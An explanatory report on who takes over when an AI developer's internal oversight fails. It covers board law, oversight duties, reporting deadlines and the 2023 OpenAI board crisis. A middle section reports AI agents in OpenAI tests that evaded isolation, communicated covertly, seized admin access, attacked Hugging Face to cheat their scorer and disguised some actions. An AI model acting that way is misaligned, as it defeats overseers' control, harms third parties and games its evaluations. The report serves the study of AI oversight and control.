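# Who takes over when an AI developer's internal oversight suddenly fails

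## What internal oversight is and what its sudden failure means

Internal oversight means the people and bodies inside an organisation who can see what it does, object, and stop it. In a company, these are mainly the board of directors, its committees, and the auditors and safety staff who keep the board informed. Oversight normally changes slowly, one seat at a time. Occasionally it stops working within days, because directors resign together, split evenly, or discover that nobody has been telling them what the company was doing. This sudden loss is an oversight failure, and whoever takes over the job afterwards, from inside or outside the company, is the successor. Before a successor takes control, there may be a control gap, a period in which nobody has both the right and the practical ability to stop the organisation.

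Most companies can survive a gap in control. Such a gap is harder for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), because its AI systems keep running while people work out who is in charge.

### Who oversees a company

Shareholders own a company but don't run it. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. A majority of directors is normally a quorum, the minimum number who must attend, and a majority of those present decides. The board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, which can have just one member. It also hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason, but they normally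 need cause if the directors' terms are staggered.

The weak point in a board's oversight is its information. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on senior managers for information. A head of research whose career would gain from a launch has a reason to play down its risks. The standard remedy is internal audit, a team that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, without management's interference. When Schuett looked in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to have one. Safety teams test models and warn about their risks, but unlike internal auditors they usually belong to management, so a chief executive can overrule or reorganise them.

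Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is supposed to help. A director meets the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

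The public benefit corporation form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to make them do so. A Delaware court confirmed the first point in July 2026, when it held in *Drakes Landing* that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the best price for shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The law firm Cooley describes the case in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026).

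### The duty to oversee

In principle, directors who ignore what their company is doing face personal liability. Their duty to oversee the company is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision, and Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes two ways to breach it. Directors may utterly fail to set up a reasonable system for bringing serious risks to the board, or they may have such a system and consciously ignore the red flags it raises. In both cases, a shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, senior executives owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

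The best-known recent application is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the company received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board's minutes for that year mention sanitation only once, when an executive reported that an audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to give it safety reports. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (Jones Day, 2019) explains that nominal compliance with food regulations did not answer the claim, because it did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

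For a company whose main product is a powerful model, safety looks like the equivalent of listeria. No court has agreed yet. Delaware judges have not automatically extended the Blue Bell reasoning to software, and as of May 2026 none had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk at all, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Nor is the trend on the plaintiffs' side. Several claims survived in the two years after the Blue Bell ruling, but since 2023 the lower court has thrown out a number of them while letting others proceed, as Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recounts. The Boeing suit followed a door plug accident on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, report that the judge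 treated the board's detailed safety reporting as a point in the directors' favour. (They work at the firm that defended Boeing.)

For a handover, a *Caremark* suit's timing matters more than its odds of success. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April 2015, but the court did not rule that the suit could go ahead until June 2019. *Caremark* usefully gives directors a reason to build reporting lines before trouble comes, but even a successful suit would not put anyone new in charge.

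### The right to give orders and the ability to have them carried out

Suppose a board dismisses the chief executive and puts the finance director in charge. She now has legal authority, the right under law or contract to give orders that others must obey, and she orders a halt to a training run. But the run continues, because the head of infrastructure has the administrator passwords for the computers, thinks the board is acting irrationally, and isn't answering his phone. He has working control, the practical ability to have orders carried out through staff, computers, money and passwords.

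At this company, the finance director has the legal authority, but someone else has the ability to stop the run. A lawyer would find no gap because the director's appointment is valid, and an engineer would find none because someone can stop the run.

### Five ways oversight fails

Oversight can fail in at least five ways, and each needs a different repair.

1. Vacancy: the seats are empty. A Delaware director can resign by email with immediate effect, so a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum can lose three members in an afternoon and be unable to do ordinary business. Somebody has to fill the seats, and the shareholders or the remaining directors are the obvious people to do it.
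2. Deadlock: the votes cancel out. Four directors split two against two over halting a training run, the motion fails, and the run goes on. Everyone who should be in the room is there, and may know all there is to know. They need a tie-breaker, such as shareholders who can remove a director, or a judge.
3. Capture: the directors answer to the person they are supposed to check. One Blue Bell director owed his whole career to the chief executive's father, according to the complaint, and the court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the son. A captured board is still a lawful board and will probably report that all is well. Its successor needs the power to override it, and has to be someone the captor can neither appoint nor dismiss.
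4. Blindness: the board might act if it knew. Blue Bell's directors heard nothing about listeria, and at OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 whose wider significance the company understood only in July. New directors would be just as blind. The remedy starts with someone who has the access and the skill to look, perhaps a monitor, meaning an outsider who checks and reports but does not run the organisation.
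5. Insolvency: the money runs out, and control drifts to whoever is owed it. MPower Financing, the student lender in *Drakes Landing*, was short of cash and could not raise equity. Its rescuers got the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a say over hiring and firing managers. Creditors want repayment and may not much mind who ends up with the assets. That is a reason to put a receiver in between: a person or agency that takes over a failed organisation, usually to sell it or wind it up.

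Real failures combine these types. Blue Bell's board, if the complaint was right, was partly captured and wholly blind. Identifying the types still matters, because an auditor sent to a deadlocked board will give both sides better information without resolving their disagreement.

### Five tests for a successor

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of control that helps specify what a successor would have to be able to do. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome, and answer for any failure to do so. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control. Drawing on theories of governance from other fields, the paper lists four conditions for control (authority, information,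 independence and accountability) and treats time as a constraint on all four.

Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment. Three of its four authors build tools for reviewing decisions, and they concede that none of the theories shows that their proposals will work. The paper is useful for judging a handover because it starts from what a person can do. With some adaptation, it provides five tests.

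The definition requires a successor to have legal authority. A successor has it if a statute, a court order, a charter or a contract obliges people in the company to obey. An outside evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish doesn't meet this requirement, however good the evaluator is. Authority alone is also not enough, because its holder may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

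They also separate technical control (whether anyone can monitor or stop an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people are in a position to decide that it should be monitored or stopped). Working control requires some of both: there must be a way to stop the system, and the person operating it must follow the successor's instructions. The best evidence of working control is a rehearsal, because a power to stop something that nobody has ever used or tested is, in their terms, only a claim.

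To meet the "information" condition, a newcomer needs competence as well as access, because access to every log in the company is little use to someone who can't tell an alarming log from a routine one.

One suggested test of a supervisor's independence is to ask who can fire them and who pays their pension. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. A successor's independence from rivals, investors and politicians also matters, because any of them might want to run a frontier developer for their own reasons.

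The last test, review with an end date, goes somewhat beyond the paper's definition, which treats accountability mainly as answering for a failure to act. A successor may instead fail by acting too much or by staying on. Rosenbacke and colleagues do propose that an emergency stop be short, that only an independent body be able to extend it, and that the company have a right to a fast appeal. The reasons for these limits apply even more strongly to someone who has taken over the whole company.

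Time affects all five tests, so it is not a separate one. A successor who meets them only a month after the model has escaped is too late. The tests also conflict, because the people who can act within the hour are mostly insiders, who have the passwords and expertise but are the least independent candidates.

### What is different about AI developers

Blue Bell could recall its ice cream, but a developer can't recall stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A successor may therefore gain working control of the company but not of the model. Someone probably has to secure the copies before the argument over who is in charge is settled.

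Whoever takes over also inherits the standing instructions given to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores its instructions but not their purpose, and keeps going after the person who set it up has moved on. There may be no list of these agents. In one 2026 survey, run for a vendor of control tools and rough by the paper's own account, 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. Stanford Law School warns that, without protected logs, a system that rewrites its own code can overwrite the record connecting its behaviour to anyone's decision, which a successor arriving late would need.

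People who can judge a frontier model have often worked for a developer, or will later, so it is hard to find someone who is both competent and independent. A successor can also own all the shares and have all the passwords, yet still lose the researchers who understand the system to a competitor.

### Tallarita's argument, and the reply

Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate governance at Harvard, based part of a broader argument on that last problem in a December 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article, weeks after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The fullest account of the reasoning is Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for the law journal Jotwell. OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge to keep profit from driving its decisions. Yet Microsoft, an investor with no formal say, could still prepare to hire Altman and key staff, which Tallarita likened to buying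 OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company whose limits on profit had no loopholes would avoid that pressure but struggle to raise capital, since investors would prefer a competitor with vaguer limits.

Tallarita's deeper objection is that corporate governance relies on the law giving somebody the right to decide what to do when something happens that no contract foresaw. That works for a factory, but the right to switch off an AI system is useless if the system has become uncontrollable. He concluded that company boards could help for a while but could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda), and he called for legal controls like those governments apply to nuclear proliferation. The judge who wrote the Blue Bell opinion has since leaned the same way, devoting part of an article on companies' use of AI to the "enduring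 importance of external regulation" (Strine 2025).

The obvious objection to a government takeover is that governments lack the means. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?* argues that technology companies already exercise something like sovereignty over their own domains, and that the usual models of regulation are inadequate for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a state's powers end at its borders, and that governments depend on the companies they regulate, for their own operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. California's SB 53 now makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risk, so the state knows more than it did in 2023, but not enough to run one of these companies.

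This reply shows that a government may fail the tests for working control and competence, but a board is still apt to fail the test for independence, as Tallarita showed. Tallarita's point about uncontrollable systems also weakens his own remedy, because an agency can't switch off a model that its developer can't switch off. Public power is useful earlier, while the switch still works but the people inside the company can't agree to use it, or won't.

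## How outsiders learn that oversight has failed

Outsiders have to know that something is wrong before they can step in while the switch still works, and most of the people who could tell them work for the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that finding out could get harder. Developers run their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them, so outsiders can learn little from public evidence about what those systems are doing.

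Outsiders can still learn of a failure if the law requires the company to report it, an employee speaks up, an outside evaluator finds it, a victim notices the damage, or the company decides to publish it. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how long some of these routes take.

### Fifty-six days at OpenAI

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and restrict their internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. While looking for a way around this, agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. Some got onto the internet without permission, and in July hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

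| Date | Days since staff first noticed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 0 | Around this date, an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | 32 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the agents and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | 40 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the shared service |
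| 7 July | 42 | With the service repaired, cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | 43 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11 July | 46 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19 July | 54 | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
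| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | 92 | Outside investigators publish their report |

People at OpenAI saw the evidence, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Responders treated the takeover as a software security flaw. They fixed the flaw, told the software's maker and let the tests restart. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

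OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though the company was assessing its own system on a case it already knew about. A rule change may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have paused the test behind the 27 June alert by default, provided someone had classed the alert as serious.

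### Legal deadlines and what starts the clock

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

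From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Because the second condition is enough, a company can't delay the deadline just by putting off its conclusion.

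The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

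The next table applies the three sets of rules to OpenAI's dates. The comparison is hypothetical because New York's law was not in force and the incident might not have met every legal definition.

| If the clock had started on | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (staff notice the traffic) | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June (first security alert) | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
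| 5 July (responders find the takeover) | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July (OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face) | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, they all fall after OpenAI told the public. Counting from 5 July puts the New York and EU deadlines before the break-in. The starting date therefore matters more here than whether a deadline is three days or fifteen, and the company chooses it first because only its staff know what they have seen.

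Legal definitions can exempt an incident from reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under these definitions, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it owed California no report.

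Once a report reaches the state, SB 53 exempts it from public records requests. The state may pass it to the governor, legislators or federal agencies, but it doesn't have to. The first anonymised summary for the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A shareholder who might want to replace the board would not normally see the original report.

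### Victims and bystanders

A developer has little power to silence the people its agents harm. Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, reported it to law enforcement and went public five days after the agents first got in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

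The weakness of this channel is that victims may not be able to identify the developer. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. The two companies did not learn that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen login details. A victim also sees only the damage to itself, not what the developer's staff knew beforehand.

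Bystanders sometimes discover from public traces that oversight has failed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The company then promised to publish rules for disclosing such behaviour.

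*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They did expose the wiki episode, but only after the event. The paper draws on interviews with 14 specialists and rates 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. Transcripts that users share publicly scored high for both feasibility and value. Unexpected connections to outside computers, the trace most like the Hugging Face case, scored high for value but low for feasibility unless a regulator can demand the data.

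### Outside evaluators

OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

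Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that the three-person team evaluated. These were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. But outsiders who arrive after oversight has failed depend on those records, and there were too many to read. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, said they had to rely on other AI models whose analysis was often wrong or missed key details (Fortune, 2026).

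OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow scope, mostly 7 to 13 July. It excluded the May sightings, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators could describe their terms and say whether it had removed anything important. They took no payment. Their account of what the agents did that week is credible, but they didn't examine whether OpenAI's oversight failed.

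Their report came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. Evaluators who need an invitation will usually arrive after the alarm has been raised, and the company can refuse them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Evaluators would then no longer have to wait for an invitation, though a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

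### Whistleblowers

An employee could in principle have reported the problem in May, eight weeks before the public heard about it. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

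Whistleblower law offers little protection to people who don't yet understand what they have seen. SB 53 protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who noticed odd traffic in May would have struggled to show reasonable cause for either belief.

SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out independent evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. One had been the contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. It isn't clear that they were trying to raise an alarm, but employees who deal with evaluators will probably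 be more careful about what they share.

### The company's own account

OpenAI went public quickly, a day after it made the connection. But its first statement, on 21 July, mentioned neither the May sighting nor the June alert (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, while OpenAI added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). The 27 June decision to let the test continue appeared in the technical report on 26 August.

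By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices about its models' behaviour to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI also told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He has a point that the problem is common. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The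 Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

These cases weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless with its test environments, but they don't show that its oversight worked. Anthropic found its cases only when it went looking, so it too had evidence that nobody had acted on. Escapes at other companies also don't weaken the most serious criticism of OpenAI, which is that on 27 June its staff traced the alert to the agents and let the test go on.

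### Telling a failure from an incident or a quarrel

An agent's escape shows that a safeguard failed, but whether oversight failed depends on what people knew and did. Most of the evidence comes from three dates: when staff first saw the problem, when someone with the power to stop it understood it, and when it stopped. In an ordinary incident, these dates are hours or a few days apart. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first two.

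Outsiders rarely get those dates at the time, so they rely on weaker signs. One is that somebody else announces the problem before the developer does. This can be a false alarm, since a victim will naturally notice damage to its own computers first. It is stronger evidence of failed oversight if the developer turns out to have had earlier warnings.

A problem that comes back after a repair is a stronger sign that oversight has failed. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting, because the repair had addressed the software but not the agents' behavior. A difficult flaw can need two repairs even in a well-run company, so it helps to ask whether the people who approved the restart knew the cause.

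A rising number of cases is harder to interpret, because an honest search also turns up more of them. The rise may be a good sign if the cases are new discoveries, but it is a bad sign if they come from old warnings that staff had already seen.

Departures and reorganisations produce many false alarms. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That might have weakened oversight or merely moved it. Outsiders can find out by asking who can now halt a test, and whether that person answers to the executive who wants it to continue.

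Boardroom quarrels get more attention than they deserve as signs of failed oversight. Directors who leak damaging stories about each other may still be overseeing the company, and a board that is uninformed or controlled by the people it is supposed to oversee may not quarrel at all. A quarrel becomes an oversight failure when the board can no longer assemble a quorum, decide what to do about a danger it knows of, or get staff to carry out its decision.

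## Who holds power inside the company in the first days

When a chief executive or a director leaves suddenly, company law nearly always provides for someone to take over. That does not guarantee that anyone will follow the successor, as OpenAI's board found over five days in November 2023.

### The default rules

If a board dismisses the chief executive, the board chooses the replacement unless the bylaws provide another method, according to the Delaware Code. No deputy moves up automatically. The directors can meet by telephone, or they can act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore block written action by not signing.

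Empty seats still count when calculating a quorum, so resignations can leave a board without one. Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors still in office may fill vacancies even without a quorum, and a sole remaining director may do so alone. This lets a depleted board keep functioning, but it also gives the last director to resign a great deal of power over who joins the board.

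Shareholders can check that power. If the remaining directors make up less than a majority of the full board, holders of 10% of the voting shares can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election. If no directors are left, the officers run the company with nobody above them until new directors are chosen. Any officer or shareholder can then call a shareholders' meeting, which needs at least ten days' notice, or ask the court to order an election. Shareholders may be able to fill the empty board sooner by signing written consents, though this takes longer when the votes are spread among thousands of people than when one person holds most of them.

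A company can change most of these rules in its charter or bylaws. OpenAI was unusual because, in 2023, a nonprofit's board controlled it. Nonprofits have no owners, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). No shareholder could vote OpenAI's directors out, so anyone who wanted them gone had to persuade them to leave.

### OpenAI, 16 to 22 November 2023

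Much of what outsiders now know comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, which went to trial in spring 2026. The people involved had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk runs a competitor, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had founded another company by the time he testified and still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

In autumn 2023 the board had three insiders and three independent directors. The insiders were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president and board chair, and Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it became feasible only after several other directors left. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying"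 and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. Brockman, who was to lose the chair but keep his post, quit in protest. McCauley later testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman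 phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

By Saturday evening investors were pressing so hard for Altman's return that Fortune (2023) thought he might be about to get his job back. That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would take charge of OpenAI. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported at the time that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, though Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had made the first contact. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Amodei was easily competent enough for the job, but he ran a direct competitor, and it's hard to see why employees who wanted Altman back would have followed him.

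On Sunday the directors said publicly that they stood by their decision. Murati, their interim chief executive, refused to put her name to what was apparently that statement. Texts shown at the trial suggest she had already rehired Altman. Overnight the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked Murati how things were going, she replied "Directionally very bad", and said she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo it.

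Early on Monday, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team (Robison, 2023). Microsoft was also ready to hire the rest of the staff, and Nadella testified that within 24 hours it had done the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's employees then threatened, in a letter to the board, to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. An early count in Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* put the signatures at 505 of 700 employees, or 72%. The total later passed 750, out of a staff usually put at about 770. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever, who had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, also signed.

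Negotiations then turned to who would sit on the new board. Microsoft executives discussed candidates with Altman by text, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered one name with a "strong, strong no". By Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) notes that he had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

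### Why the board lost

OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, and five days later it voted to reinstate him. It had the legal authority to do both and nobody overruled it, but it could not make the dismissal last.

Murati was the directors' link to the staff. She already led research, product and safety, and seemed well qualified to take over. But according to Toner's testimony, Murati didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and didn't realize that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Toner also said that Murati didn't want to tell her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. So hundreds of employees were judging the decision without knowing that their new chief had supplied much of the evidence for it. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

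Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, provided it with custom-built supercomputers and cloud services, and obtained a licence to its technology, as the Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. It also had a right to take part in major decisions that affected how OpenAI sold that technology, but evidently not in the choice of chief executive, since Nadella heard about the dismissal only when it happened. Microsoft could have threatened to cut off the computers, but its most effective move was to offer the staff a place to work where they would have the money, the machines and the licence.

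The offer also made the board's last resort, letting the company fail, much less effective. A nonprofit's directors may, in principle, prefer a ruined company to one that betrays its purpose. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with the mission. But if the employees all moved to Microsoft, the research would continue there, outside the directors' control. Nadella made much the same point in court about what would happen if OpenAI imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

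The board also said little about why it had fired Altman. Its announcement gave one general reason and no examples, and Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors he spoke to. The directors did have specific allegations about OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its startup fund, and what he had told the board about product releases such as ChatGPT. They may have kept quiet to protect Murati and Sutskever, or because they feared being sued. Employees heard a good deal from Altman's side that weekend but very little from the board.

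If the board had given a fuller explanation, with Murati publicly behind it, fewer employees would probably have signed the letter, and the board might have had time to negotiate over something other than its own resignation. But an explanation would not have changed who owned the computers, and some employees, including Sutskever, held equity that would lose value if the company collapsed, while the independent directors held none.

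### The case against the board

Many people thought the board was badly run and deserved the treatment it got. MacLellan (2023), writing before the outcome was known, described directors "massively bungling a CEO's firing" and putting the business at risk. Nadella called it "amateur city" and told the court that he suspected jealousies. On this view, the staff and investors did what shareholders would have done at an ordinary company.

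Sutskever's own testimony is the best support for it. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had been gathering material for about a year, according to RTÉ, yet he hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described in his memo, and he didn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so. In one passage, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review; he had relied on Murati's account. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but little further investigation had been done.

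Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

After the settlement, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but not the full report. According to the summary, the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the company's finances. The summary also said that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman, though his conduct did not require it, and that it acted hastily, without a full inquiry or warning to important partners. Both sides can cite these findings, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying interviews and documents.

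The criticism of the board's procedure is right, but that doesn't mean the people who reversed its decision were well placed to judge it. Sutskever testified that he had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI, except probably Murati, before sending it to the directors, so most of those who signed the letter can't have known what was in it. Murati and Sutskever, who knew the most, changed sides without taking back their complaints. Murati still described Altman in 2026 as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)), though she said her concerns were entirely about management. Sutskever reversed himself, in what he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company.

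Microsoft and the staff effectively controlled the company and together had more technical competence than the directors, but neither was independent. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella said that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". Pressure from Microsoft and the staff may have corrected a mistake in 2023, but it would have worked just as well against a board that had its facts right. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

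### What public authorities did

No court or government body took over during the five days, and none is known to have tried. It is unclear whose order to halt a model the staff would have obeyed. The board had the right to give such an order. Murati might have been able to get it carried out on Saturday, but Shear, a newcomer facing a revolt, probably could not have done so on Monday. This was not tested, because no dangerous model is known to have needed stopping.

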